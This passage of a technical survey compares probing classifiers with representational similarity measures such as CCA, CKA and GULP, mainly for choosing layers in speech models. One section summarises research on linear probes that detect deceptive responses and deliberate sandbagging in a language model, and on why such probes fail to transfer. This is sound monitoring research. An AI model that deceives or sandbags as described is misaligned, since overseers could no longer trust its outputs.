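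Averaging the correlations can also understate how well a layer separates classes. Suppose three equally common vowels differ only in tongue height, and a layer places them at −1, 0 and 1 along one direction, with no spread and no information about the vowels anywhere else. A logistic probe identifies all three perfectly. But three classes have two discriminant directions, and here the correlations are 1 and 0, so their average is 0.5. With even a little spread, a regression probe almost never picks the middle vowel, because its output for that vowel is the same for every frame and one of the other two outputs is nearly always higher. Assigning each frame to the vowel with the nearest average avoids this error.

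CCA with phone labels and a linear phone probe are two summaries of almost the same fit, so a study that reports both has less independent evidence than it might seem. When they disagree about the best layer, the cause is usually how each method summarizes the fit, the regularization penalty, or how the examples were averaged, rather than information about phones that only one method can detect.

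### Comparing two layers as an average over tasks

CCA can find discriminant directions even without labels. *Joint association and classification analysis of multi-view data* (2018) considers two sets of measurements of the same examples that are related only through the examples' classes. CCA between the two sets then finds the directions that best separate the classes in each. If the sets have other things in common, the discriminant directions are only some of those that CCA finds. Two layers of a speech model share information about the speaker, the loudness and the background noise as well as phones, and a similarity score combines all of it.

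Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, worked out what this combination amounts to. Let X and Y now be two representations of the same n frames, with centred columns. Let z be a target, a column of n numbers that someone might want to read from a layer, such as the pitch in each frame. The weights w for reading z from X are those that maximise:

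$$\frac{1}{n} z^\top X w - \frac{1}{2} w^\top G_X w$$

The first term rewards a readout Xw that lines up with the target. The second is a penalty on the weights, and the matrix G_X determines which weights are expensive. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weights and, from them, the best readout:

$$w^* = \frac{1}{n} G_X^{-1} X^\top z, \qquad X w^* = K_X z, \qquad K_X = \frac{1}{n} X G_X^{-1} X^\top$$

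The same steps give K_Y z as the best readout from Y. The inner product of the two readouts, zᵀK_X K_Y z, measures how much they agree on this one target.

Now average over many targets. Suppose the values of z on different frames are uncorrelated and have variance 1, so that the average of zzᵀ is the identity matrix. The average agreement is then the trace of K_X K_Y, meaning the sum of its diagonal entries. Dividing by the average agreement of each layer with itself gives a normalised score:

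$$S(X, Y) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_X K_Y)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_X^2)\, \operatorname{tr}(K_Y^2)}}$$

The familiar measures result from different penalties. In the table, C_X is the covariance matrix XᵀX/n, and the second row assumes layers of equal width.

| Penalty matrix G_X | How the readout works | Resulting score |
|---|---|---|
| A constant times the identity | Each neuron's weight is proportional to its covariance with the target | Linear CKA |
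| C_X | Ordinary least-squares regression | Mean squared canonical correlation |
| C_X + λI | Ridge regression, with a penalty of λ on large weights | Regularised CCA, suitably normalised |

The second row follows because, with that penalty, K_X is the matrix that projects any target onto the column space of X, and the trace of the product of two such matrices is the sum of the squared cosines of the principal angles. The first row is the limit of the third as λ grows. A very heavy penalty prevents the readout from correcting for neurons that duplicate one another, so if 100 neurons all track loudness, loudness dominates the readout. This also explains why CKA depends so much on the directions with the most variance.

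Two layers can also be compared on the single target where they agree most or least, instead of on average. Harvey and colleagues show that, for targets of length 1, the highest and lowest agreement are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (K_X K_Y + K_Y K_X)/2. They also show that if two suitably normalised representations are close in Procrustes distance, their readouts must be close on average. The converse can fail when the difference between K_X and K_Y is spread over many directions.

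### What kind of average this is

The assumption that target values are uncorrelated between frames matters a lot, because it means that two nearly identical frames 20 milliseconds apart are as likely to have opposite values as similar ones. To a speech researcher, almost every such target is noise, closer to the shuffled labels in a control experiment than to phones or pitch. In their appendix, Harvey and colleagues sketch a way to relax this assumption by favouring targets that change smoothly across similar inputs, but they leave a full study to later work. Their results also cover only regression, whereas phone probes are usually classifiers.

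A second limitation is that agreement between two readouts doesn't measure the accuracy of either. Suppose half the variance of a target comes from a signal that only X contains and the other half from an unrelated signal that only Y contains. Least-squares probes on the two layers would each explain 50% of the target's variance, but their outputs would be uncorrelated, so this target would add nothing to the similarity score.

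The average accuracy over all these targets would not help in choosing a layer. On a layer with d independent neurons, an unpenalised regression explains on average d/(n − 1) of the variance of an uncorrelated target, whatever the layer contains. This share is the chance level of CCA from the previous section, and all of it is overfitting. Layers differ only in which targets they make easy to read, so choosing between them requires specifying the targets.

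In CCA, the mean squared canonical correlation between a layer X and a matrix Y is the average R² of linear probes that predict independent targets in Y's column space from X. If Y is the one-hot matrix of phone labels from a transcript, each target assigns a number to each phone, and there are 38 independent targets after centring. If Y is another layer, such as one from a different model, the targets are that layer's directions.

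### GULP, a distance built from prediction

Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues had already built a measure of this kind in *GULP* (2022), whose name stands for "uniform linear probing". They trained a ridge regression on each of two representations, with the same penalty λ, and defined the distance as the largest gap between the two sets of predictions over all targets of limited size. In the notation above, with G_X = C_X + λI, they compute it as:

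$$d_\lambda^2(X, Y) = \lVert K_X - K_Y \rVert_F^2$$

Like regularised CCA, this distance moves from CCA towards CKA as λ grows. For any positive λ, it is zero only if the representations are identical apart from a rotation or reflection.

The formula gives an upper limit on the worst case in the definition, because the proof moves the maximum over targets inside the average over inputs, which can make the result larger. For example, for two layers that share one direction and differ in one, with no penalty, the formula gives 2, but the largest squared gap for a target of length 1 is 1. Harvey and colleagues show that the formula is exactly the average squared gap over uncorrelated targets, which is probably the better way to read it.

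Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested GULP on 37 image classifiers. They trained regressions on 5,000 images and measured how much the predictions from each pair of classifiers differed on new images. For each penalty they tried, GULP with that penalty ranked the pairs more accurately than CKA, CCA or PWCCA. But the labels were random numbers drawn separately for each image, which are the kind of labels the formula averages over. In preliminary experiments with logistic regression, GULP no longer predicted the differences.

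### A worked example

A layer with two neurons is enough to show how a probe and a similarity score can give different results. Let u, v and w be centred, mutually perpendicular columns of norm 1, with one entry per frame. Half the frames are voiced, like the "z" in "zoo", and half are voiceless, like the "s" in "sue". Column v has one value for voiced frames and the opposite value for voiceless ones. Column u depends on the speaker and w on the background noise, and neither is related to voicing.

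The first layer is X = [10u, v]. Its speaker neuron has 100 times the variance of its voicing neuron. The table compares X with three other layers, using ordinary CKA, unpenalised CCA and a linear probe for voicing.

| Layer compared with X | CKA | Mean squared canonical correlation | Probe accuracy on X | Probe accuracy on the other layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y = [10u, w] | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
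| Z = [u, 10v] | 0.02 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| T = [10w, v] | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 100% | 100% |

The CKA values follow from the inner products between neurons. Only the speaker neurons overlap between X and Y, with an inner product of 100, so CKA is 100²/(100² + 1²), or 0.9999. Both pairs of neurons overlap between X and Z, but each inner product is only 10, so CKA is (10² + 10²)/(100² + 1²), or 0.02.

By CKA, Y is almost identical to X, but it is the only one of the three layers from which a probe can't read voicing. The speaker neuron dominates both X and Y, so their readouts agree almost perfectly for most targets, and voicing is one of the few exceptions. With no penalty, the agreement between X and Y ranges from 1 for the target u to 0 for the target v, and these extremes show the problem more clearly than the average does.

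CCA gives Z the right score here because the probe has no penalty and can undo the difference in scale. But CCA gives both Y and T a score of 0.5, even though only one of them has kept voicing, because half the directions match in each case and the score doesn't depend on which half.

CKA's low score for Z reflects a real difference between X and Z, although their unpenalised accuracy is the same. With a ridge penalty of 1, a regression recovers only half the strength of the voicing signal from X, compared with 99% from Z. Accuracy stays at 100% in this noiseless case because the classes are still on the correct sides of the boundary. With noise and few training examples, voicing would be much easier to learn from Z, which matters when training a heavily regularised model on a small corpus.

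### Usable information

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, put probes and similarity scores into a single framework. Their starting point is a definition that they take from Xu and colleagues' 2020 work on information under computational constraints. Choose a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Let H_V(z) be the lowest average cross-entropy that a member of V can reach without the activations, and H_V(z | X) the lowest with them. The usable information in X about z is the difference:

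$$I_V(X \to z) = H_V(z) - H_V(z \mid X)$$

If 39 phones are equally common, predicting them without the activations gives a cross-entropy of at least 5.3 bits per frame. If the best linear probe lowers this to 1.3 bits, the layer has 4 bits of linearly usable information about phones. A probe's cross-entropy on held-out frames thus estimates H_V(z | X), and choosing between a linear probe and an MLP means choosing V. Usable information can increase from one layer to the next, which explains the fall in probe error that Alain and Bengio found.

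The paper defines two kinds of similarity in these terms. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither has usable information about it that the other lacks. They are representationally similar if the same holds when the task is to recover everything about the input. To score representational similarity, Almudévar and Ortega find the map in V that best reconstructs one representation from the other and compute its R². They do this in both directions and keep the lower value.

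This score never falls when V gets larger. The layers X and Z from the example score 0.04 if V contains only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but 1 if V contains all linear maps. Whether two layers are similar therefore depends on which maps can be applied when they are used. CKA seems to correspond to the more restricted V. In fully connected image networks, variation in the restricted score accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA, compared with 65% for SVCCA.

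Almudévar and Ortega prove that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, provided that composing any two maps in V gives another map in V. If each layer can be reconstructed perfectly from the other, any prediction that can be made from one can also be made from the other. By the same logic, two layers that are equivalent for a task are also equivalent for simpler versions of it. For example, layers that are equivalent for identifying 39 phones are also equivalent for telling voiced phones from voiceless ones.

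Two layers can support the same task without being similar, because they can differ in everything the task doesn't need. X and T are an extreme case, with a CKA of almost zero and perfect voicing probes on both. The same pattern appeared across 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 models. As the reconstruction score approached 1, one network's layer could almost certainly replace the other's and keep at least 95% of the original accuracy, but many pairs with low scores also passed that test. The models were all supervised image classifiers and none was a transformer, so nobody has yet shown how closely speech models follow the pattern.

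### How similar is similar enough?

A footnote in the paper defines "similar" in the theorem as exactly equivalent. The worked example shows that near equivalence doesn't guarantee similar probe accuracy. X and Y reconstruct each other with a score of 100/101, or about 0.99, when any linear map is allowed, but a voicing probe is perfect on one and at chance on the other.

A short calculation shows what a high but imperfect score does guarantee. Suppose layer B reconstructs layer A linearly with a score of 1 − δ, and the direction in A that carries the label has a share s of A's variance. In the worst case, the entire reconstruction error falls on that direction. The R² with which B can reconstruct the label direction is then:

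$$R^2_{\text{label}} \ge 1 - \frac{\delta}{s}$$

If the score is 0.99, B must retain at least 90% of a direction that has a tenth of A's variance, but the guarantee is zero for a direction that has a hundredth. The voicing direction's share of the variance in X and δ are both 1/101, so Y can lose that direction completely.

A similarity score is therefore enough evidence of equal task performance only when it indicates an exact match or when the direction relevant to the task is large enough to affect the score. A researcher needs labels to check the direction's size, and running the probe with those labels is easier.

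### Representation and function can come apart in both directions

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) conclude that the same function can arise from different representations, which is consistent with the theorem. They also conclude that the same representation can support different functions, which at first seems to contradict it.

They analyse networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity, where the output for an input x is W₂W₁x and the hidden representation is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, one can replace the weights as follows:

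$$W_1 \to Q W_1, \qquad W_2 \to W_2 Q^{-1}$$

The hidden representation can change enormously without changing the output, because Q and its inverse cancel. In one demonstration, a network had to place items in a hierarchy of categories. The researchers chose weights that arranged the items' hidden representations in the shape of an elephant, and the network still solved the task perfectly. The hidden layer can also carry input signals irrelevant to the task, as long as W₂ removes them.

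Unregularised CCA and a newly trained unregularised probe can both undo Q, but Q can change CKA and RSA scores a lot. Adding irrelevant signals lowers CCA scores as well. When Braun and colleagues used linear regression to predict one network's hidden layer from another's, success depended mainly on whether the layers carried such signals, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function.

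In the reverse case, changing W₂ but not W₁ changes the output and leaves the hidden representation the same. For example, two networks could both have the hidden layer X = [10u, v]. One network's output weights select v, so it outputs voicing, and the other's select u, so it outputs the speaker. Every similarity score between their hidden layers is perfect, even though the networks do different things.

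The two papers use "function" in different senses. Almudévar and Ortega mean what the best readout could extract from a representation, and a new voicing probe would be equally accurate on both networks. Braun and colleagues mean what a network's own output weights do with the representation. The first sense is the relevant one for choosing a layer of wav2vec 2.0, because a speech recogniser trained on the frozen activations replaces the model's own readout. Amnesic probing and similar interventions test function in the second sense.

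The first sense also requires training a new readout. Braun and colleagues simulated a network whose weights drifted among solutions with identical outputs, and a linear decoder trained on the original hidden layer soon failed. Similarly, a phone probe trained on a speech model before fine-tuning may do badly afterwards, even if the phonetic information is still there. Researchers would need to train a new probe to tell whether the information was lost or only rearranged.

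Separately trained networks often resemble one another, even though their representations are this free to vary. Braun and colleagues tested whether good performance on new data, robustness to noise in the inputs, or robustness to noise in the weights could explain this, and only robustness to noise in the weights narrowed the choice of representations enough. It favours solutions with small hidden activations and small output weights. For those solutions, the training data completely determine the inner products between the inputs' hidden representations, which are what CKA and RSA compare. Training that favours small weights could have a similar effect. High similarity between two trained networks may therefore reflect a shared tendency towards small activations and weights, as well as a shared task.

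The proofs apply only to linear networks, but some of the freedom remains in nonlinear ones. The researchers took a network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits and adjusted its weights until its activations on 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The adjustment didn't change the network's predicted class for any image in the training set.

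## Experiments that ran both on the same model

A probe and a subspace comparison can disagree about the same model even if neither contains a mistake. The disagreement may come from the model, the labels, the inputs or the timing of the measurements. Several studies have run both methods on the same model, and in most of them we can make a good guess at the cause.

### A flat probe and a changing representation

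Saphra and Lopez (2018) concluded in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA* that probes are ineffective for studying how a language model learns. Their model was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with an embedding layer and two recurrent layers above it. They trained it to predict the next word on 227 million words of Wikipedia for 50 epochs, or passes through the data, and analysed a copy saved after each epoch.

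In one analysis, Saphra and Lopez trained probes to predict tags, such as a word's part of speech, from each layer. The results hardly changed over the model's 50 training epochs, whether the tag belonged to the word the model had just read or to the next one. Meanwhile, the model's predictions kept improving, and SVCCA scores between each layer and its final state showed that the activations were changing substantially. They used only SVCCA for the rest of the study.

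"Understanding Learning Dynamics of Language Models with SVCCA" linked similarity scores to particular properties by training separate LSTMs, called taggers, to predict the next word's tag, and comparing each layer of the language model with the corresponding layer of a tagger. The language model's recurrent layers were most similar to those of the part-of-speech tagger. They were least similar to those of the tagger for the article's topic, and that similarity took the longest to settle during training.

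To estimate the highest similarity they could expect, Saphra and Lopez trained a second language model of the same design from a different random start. The similarity between the two models peaked near 0.64, so a score of 0.5 against a tagger should be compared with 0.64 rather than 1. For a lower baseline, they compared the language model with taggers trained on shuffled tags, and these scores were above zero. The language model was less similar to the real topic tagger than to the one trained on shuffled topic tags. Saphra and Lopez suggest that the language model had discarded the context it would need to identify the topic. The result also shows that a tagger trained on shuffled tags isn't a no-information baseline, since it still learns something about words from the text.

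### Did the probes fail?

Word identity probably explains some of the flatness, because a probe that recognises the current word can usually predict its tag after one epoch about as well as after 50. Saphra and Lopez raise this problem. But word identity doesn't explain the flat results for the next word, which the model hasn't read yet.

The LSTM study may have started measuring too late, since its first checkpoint came after the model had trained on all 227 million words. In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) probed BERT for nine properties and added 29 checkpoints from the first 20,000 training updates. Part-of-speech probes improved steeply between 1,000 and 10,000 updates, then levelled off. By then BERT had processed about 133 million word pieces. An LSTM may learn at a different pace, but a first measurement after 227 million words would have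 missed most of this improvement in BERT.

The SVCCA results also depended on labels, because the taggers need the same labels as a probe. They also varied with the choice of tagger. When Saphra and Lopez switched to taggers for the current word, similarity to the coarse part-of-speech tagger fell sharply, and a tagger with finer categories, trained on a different corpus, scored higher.

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues treated each probe's weights as a subspace, with one direction per class, and measured the principal angles between probes from successive checkpoints. The subspaces turned by about 45 degrees per checkpoint during the steep phase. Near the end of training they were still turning by 5 to 20 degrees, long after part-of-speech scores had levelled off. This is the pattern that had led Saphra and Lopez to distrust probes.

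Some of that movement may come from the probes, because retraining a probe on an unchanged layer can give somewhat different weights. But the code length for parts of speech also kept falling, which means the tags were becoming easier to learn from BERT's activations, although the probe's score didn't reflect this.

Angles between separate training runs are harder to interpret because separately trained networks have no common orientation. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues take angles of over 80 degrees between runs with different random starts as a sign that the subspaces are sensitive to initial conditions, but we should expect angles close to 90 degrees even if the runs encode parts of speech in equivalent ways. Probes found each property at a similar depth across runs, which is more useful to know when choosing a layer.

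Tanibata and colleagues later used probes to track learning in two speech models, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. At checkpoints of each model, they trained probes to predict five properties, including pitch, stress and phone identity. The order in which the models learned the properties depended on how far each property was from the raw sound. The layer where probes did best changed between HuBERT's two training stages, but the team found no comparable shift in wav2vec 2.0, which has a single training objective.

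### A model with known coordinates

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) suggests that a measure can be useful even if it doesn't change while the model improves, contrary to what Saphra and Lopez assumed. Using much simpler data than theirs, Park trained small transformers on geometry questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The training data identified the cities only by arbitrary ID numbers and included the answers but never the coordinates, so a linear probe could test whether a model's representations encoded where the cities were.

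In a model trained on angles, the probe's R² rose slightly before the model's accuracy did. After about the first 15% of training, the arrangement of the cities in the activations stayed almost fixed while accuracy kept rising. Park judged this from plots of the main directions of variation, so Park could have missed small changes. The later gain in accuracy seems to have come mostly from changes in how the model used the representation, and neither a coordinate probe nor a comparison between checkpoints would detect such a change.

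Park used CKA to compare the finished models. On six of the seven tasks, a probe could recover the coordinates with an R² close to 1, yet CKA between models trained on different tasks was as low as 0.48. Cities formed threads in the models trained on distances and separate clusters in those trained on compass directions. A coordinate probe can succeed if just two of the 256 directions encode the coordinates well, whereas CKA depends on all of them.

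Park took a model trained on all seven tasks and fine-tuned it on one task at a time to teach it 100 invented cities. The model could use the new cities in the other tasks if it had learned them from angle questions, but not if it had learned them from distance questions. Transfer between two tasks tended to be better when models trained separately on those tasks had higher CKA, and distance had the lowest CKA of the six tasks.

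A probe could also detect the problem, but only if it was tested on the invented cities. Park took models fine-tuned on pairs of tasks, trained coordinate probes on the original cities, and applied them to the invented ones. The errors were nearly ten times larger when the pair included distance. However, the link between CKA and transfer is noisy, and with so few tasks, one unusual task like distance can strongly influence it.

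### Single frames and whole utterances

Chrupała and colleagues used both RSA and probes on their three speech models and the untrained copies. Each method had a single-frame and a whole-utterance version. The table summarises how well each combination separated the trained models from the untrained ones.

| Method | Transformer | Two recurrent models |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on single frames | Clearly | Weakly |
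| Probe on whole utterances | Clearly | Clearly |
| RSA on single frames | Poorly | Poorly |
| RSA on whole utterances | Clearly | Clearly |

Single-frame RSA correlated the similarity of activations across pairs of frames with a label that was 1 if both frames belonged to the same phone and 0 otherwise. For whole utterances, RSA used activations averaged over time and compared the phone transcriptions by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one transcription into the other.

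They suggest that single-frame RSA failed because so few pairs have the same phone. With 39 equally common phones, only one random pair in 39 matches. If activations are one standard deviation more similar in matching pairs than in other pairs, the correlation is only 0.16, compared with 0.45 if half the pairs matched.

This can't be the whole explanation. If training raised the gap from half a standard deviation to two, the correlation would still rise from 0.08 to 0.30, which would be easy to see. A second likely cause is that RSA gives no special weight to the neurons that matter for phones. Two frames of the same vowel can have quite different activations because the speakers or neighbouring sounds differ. A probe can learn to ignore such differences, but they lower an RSA score, as Higy, Gelderloos and colleagues (2021) point out in *Discrete representations in neural models of spoken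 language*. Repeating single-frame RSA with equal numbers of matching and non-matching pairs would help separate the two explanations.

The clear results for whole utterances also call for some caution, because part of the gap between trained and untrained models comes from averaging over time. In untrained recurrent models, this averaging leaves vectors close to zero that contain little information. The two versions of RSA also use different targets, since edit distance depends on the order of the phones and a same-or-different label doesn't.

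One of the recurrent models had learned to match spoken captions to images, which created another possible confound. Captions of similar images often contain the same words, so a layer that represented only image content could still score well on phone similarity. When Chrupała and colleagues controlled for image similarity, the upper layers' activations still helped predict the similarity of the transcriptions.

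In their follow-up study, Higy and colleagues examined models that replace a layer's activations with codes from a fixed list, and again found that the result depended on the measure. In a model trained to match speech with images, long lists of 512 or 1,024 codes generally scored better on measures applied to full utterances. Shorter lists scored better on the ABX test, which checks whether a recording of "beg" is closer to another "beg" than to "bag". The short clips used in ABX tests seem to put long lists at a disadvantage. The survey *Visually grounded models of spoken language* (2021) reports similar disagreement about which layers encode phones best and how much phone information untrained models contain.

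### What phone and speaker probes miss

A trained phone probe can fail to detect an improvement in a representation because it has already learned to ignore the interfering information. When Liu and colleagues removed the speaker directions from a small CPC model, the phone probe's error rose slightly, from 36.5% to 37.2%, but the error on ABX tests that compared recordings from different speakers fell from 8.1% to 6.7%. ABX uses distances between activations without fitting any weights, so removing speaker differences lowers its error.

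The directions also worked for new speakers. Liu and colleagues found speaker directions in recordings of 251 people and removed them from recordings of 40 others, which lowered the small model's ABX error from 7.5% to 6.4%. For another model, APC, subtracting the average activation worked slightly better across speakers than removing the directions.

They also looked at how speaker and phone information share the main directions of a larger CPC model. They averaged the activations for every combination of speaker and phone and took the 13 directions along which these averages varied most. Ten aligned only with phone directions and one only with a speaker direction. The other two aligned with both. They distinguished male from female voices and carried some phonetic information.

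Mohamed and colleagues then tested whether the separation of phone and speaker directions is related to probe accuracy, using six trained speech models and two untrained baselines. Their CRV score measures how much phone variance is left after removing speaker directions. The rank correlation between this score and phone-probe accuracy across layers was significant in every trained model, and was 0.54 when they pooled the data. It was 1.0 in CPC, but that model has only four recurrent layers, which makes a perfect correlation more likely to occur by chance.

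Separation from speaker directions is not enough for good phone accuracy. An untrained HuBERT also had a fairly high CRV in its final layers, though lower than the trained models. How evenly the phone averages spread over different directions was a better predictor of phone accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.94 in the pooled data and 0.69 to 0.90 within each trained model. This is partly expected, since a linear probe can separate phones more easily when their averages differ in many directions. Both measures use the same phone labels, so they are not independent evidence that a layer is good.

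The results for speakers were much weaker. An even spread of speaker averages predicted speaker-probe accuracy significantly only in wav2vec 2.0 and data2vec. Mohamed and colleagues couldn't explain why but suspect it has to do with developers designing these models with speech recognition in mind.

*Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) ran both analyses on wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin or Vietnamese, using test recordings in those four languages and Thai. Phone and tone probes were somewhat more accurate when the model had trained on the test language, and this advantage appeared around layers 4 to 6. The separation between phone and speaker directions showed no such pattern. The two results are compatible because training on a language can move its phones further apart without changing the angle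 between phone and speaker directions.

Tone directions were also largely separate from phone and speaker directions. Tone and phone directions were most separate for Mandarin, less so for Vietnamese and least for Thai. This order matched how independent tones and phones are in the languages themselves. On a scale where 0 means complete independence, the dependence between tone and a syllable's final consonant was 0.002 in Mandarin, 0.134 in Vietnamese and 0.179 in Thai. Three languages would fall in the predicted order one time in six by chance, so this is only a hint that the separation in the model reflects the independence of tones and phones in the language.

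### A probe that fails on new data

When a probe does badly on new data, the property may be missing from the activations, or the probe may have learned the wrong direction. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, studied this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 2024 language model. They trained a probe to distinguish deceptive from honest responses in role-playing scenarios, then tested it in three other settings. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that it scores a deceptive response higher than an honest one, so guessing gives 0.5.

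The probe transferred fairly well to one setting, with an AUROC of 0.874. It did worse at detecting sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a task (0.606), and false reports about insider trading (0.706). To find out whether the information was there, Yoo and Skapars trained new probes on the new settings' own labels, using only the 100 main directions of variation, or principal components, from the role-playing data. These probes reached 0.869 to 0.950. The information was available, so the original probe had learned a direction that didn't transfer.

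They then searched for a better subspace. Starting with no components, they repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC in the new setting, refitting the probe on the role-playing data each time. The resulting subspaces had 8 to 15 components on average, depending on the setting. The table gives the results for the two harder settings.

| Probe trained on role-playing data | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
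|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labels from the new setting | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The gains of 0.22 and 0.23 in the bottom row have a serious caveat, which is that the search used labels from the new setting. Yoo and Skapars measured performance on examples that the search hadn't used, but the selection is still a limited form of training on the new data. For example, the search can drop any component whose weight has the wrong sign there. Yoo and Skapars describe the result as an upper bound.

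Without those labels, the right components were hard to find. Choosing the ones with the most variance did much worse in both harder settings, and choosing the ones with the largest weights in the original probe did about as well as using all activations. In a more promising approach, shown in the middle row, Yoo and Skapars had a language model describe each component from the role-playing examples where its value was highest and lowest, then rate how likely the component was to help detect deception elsewhere. The 19 top-rated components closed 78% of the gap to the upper bound for insider-trading reports, but only 25% for sandbagging. These results come from one layer of one model and a single training set of 231 labelled responses.

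The same first step would help when a probe trained to identify phones in audiobooks fails on telephone calls. If a new probe trained on labelled calls does well, the layer still encodes the phones, and the old probe failed because its directions were wrong for calls.

### Equal scores with different neurons

Sometimes probes and similarity scores both miss a difference between networks. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, some with an extra loss term that encouraged individual neurons to specialise in one digit. Accuracy stayed at about 98.5%, and average CKA with the ordinary networks was 0.976 with or without the extra term. RSA scores were nearly the same, at 0.961 and 0.958.

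The difference appeared when they compared how the neurons were organised. They treated each neuron as a point, defined by its responses to the inputs, and used Gromov–Wasserstein distance to compare the shapes of the clouds these points formed. On a similarity scale based on this distance, specialised networks scored 0.502 when compared with ordinary ones, while ordinary networks scored 0.958 when compared with each other. The specialised networks were also slightly less accurate on heavily blurred digits, at 28% compared with 32%.

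A rotation of the activations can turn specialised neurons into mixed ones, but neither CKA nor a newly trained linear probe is sensitive to rotation. This limitation matters a lot to someone who wants to know what individual neurons do, or who takes a high score as evidence that a network works like a brain, but little to someone who wants to train a speech recogniser on a frozen layer.

Bertram and colleagues also found that similarity scores can miss differences between groups of neurons, using recordings from the retina and visual cortex of mice. A well-chosen 5% of the neurons was enough for near-maximal similarity to the full population. Groups drawn from a few clusters of response types scored about as high as groups that covered the whole range. The accuracy of a simple classifier sometimes did differ between the two kinds of group. In one set of recordings from the visual cortex,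 it was 0.80 for the broad group and 0.20 for the clustered one, which is a good reason to run a classifier alongside the similarity scores.

### Diagnosing a disagreement

When similarity is high but a probe performs poorly, the similarity score often reflects something other than the property of interest. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. Pairs of untrained models had a higher average CKA (0.864) than pairs of trained ones (0.612), so a high score was not evidence of shared learning. A probe trained to predict whether one model's answers would be correct was right 66% of the time on other models, only about three percentage points better than always guessing the more common outcome.

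Some of the high CKA may come from using too few inputs. The pessimistic estimate of the CKA floor for unrelated layers of 3,000 neurons is 0.79 with 800 inputs and 0.94 with 200. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that an existing method for tracing a language model's origin uses only 200 inputs.

The reverse case, a strong probe with low similarity, is usually less worrying. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) compared models that predict the properties of materials. Two of them, ORB v2 and MACE, had quite different geometry according to CKA, but linear predictions of some properties were similarly accurate for both. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect such cases. High linear CKA guarantees that ridge regression can predict one representation well from the other, but the converse doesn't hold.

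The table below applies when a researcher has measured a phone probe's accuracy on one layer and that layer's similarity to a reference, such as a good phone layer in another model or the same layer at an earlier checkpoint. "High" and "low" are relative to a floor and a ceiling.

| Probe | Similarity | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Both layers contain phones in a similar form | Confirm that an untrained copy scores lower on both |
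| High | High | Both scores reflect familiar speakers or recordings | Test the probe on new speakers and shuffle the pairings within each speaker |
| High | Low | The layers differ in scale or in information unrelated to phones | Compute regularised CCA between each layer and the phone labels, on held-out data |
| High | Low | A few extreme inputs dominate the similarity score | Remove the inputs with the largest activations and recompute it |
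| High | Low | The probe memorises words or does much of the work itself | Compare code lengths, or use a control task if the property suits one |
| Low | High | Phones account for little of the layers' variance | Compute CCA with the phone labels instead of the other layer |
| Low | High | There are too few inputs for the width of the layers | Use debiased CKA and shuffled pairings |
| Low | High | The probe comes from different data or an earlier checkpoint | Train a new probe on the current layer and data |
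| Low | Low | The layer lacks phone information or stores it nonlinearly | Try an MLP probe, then other layers |
| Low | Low | The frames are out of step with the labels and with the reference | Run the same code on spectrogram features, which should predict phones well above chance |

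## How well each score predicts downstream performance

Researchers usually compute a probe's accuracy or a similarity score as a substitute for a result that would take much longer to get. They may want to know which layer of a speech model to use, which of several models to use, or whether two models will make the same mistakes. Evidence that a score predicts one of these isn't evidence that it predicts the others. For example, the accuracy of a linear phone probe ranks the layers within most speech models in much the same order as phone recognition performance would. But layers from different models can have equally high probe accuracy and still perform quite differently at phone recognition.

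### Which layer to use

The best-known evidence on choosing a layer comes from Pasad and colleagues, who in 2022 compared their similarity scores with performance on downstream tasks. They froze wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT and trained task models on one layer at a time, using every layer of the small versions and every other layer of the large ones. The tasks were phone recognition, speech recognition and several that involve identifying the purpose of a spoken command.

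Ranking layers by their similarity to word labels gave nearly the same order as ranking them by task performance, with a mean rank correlation of 0.90 over ten combinations of task and model. Similarity to phone labels also predicted performance well on phone and speech recognition, but much less well on the command tasks, which depend more on words.

A common way to avoid choosing a layer is to give the task model a weighted sum of all layers and let it learn the weights as it trains on the task. The layer with the largest weight may not be the one that performs best on its own. In the same experiments, the learned weights had a mean rank correlation of only 0.66 with the layers' individual performance. One likely reason is that neighbouring layers contain much the same information, so the task model can divide the weight between them in many ways without changing its output.

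Music models have the same problem. *Layer-wise Investigation of Large-Scale Self-Supervised Music Representation Models* (Zhou, Zhou and Chen, 2025) tested two models on 14 performance measures, such as accuracy at identifying genres. The layer with the largest learned weight was the best single layer in only 4 of the 28 cases. The best single layer beat the weighted sum of all layers in 20 cases and lost in 6. For genre, one model scored 85.5% with its fifth layer alone and 80.0% with the weighted sum. Picking the best of many layers probably inflates the single-layer results a little, but not by five points.

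Pasad and colleagues also found that one layer was often enough. In three of the four speech models, the best layer improved speech recognition by a relative 4 to 9% over the weighted sum of layers. For the command tasks, the best layer was always among the top three by similarity to word labels. For phone and speech recognition, it was among the top six by similarity to either set of labels, which is less helpful because it rules out only half the layers in a 12-layer model.

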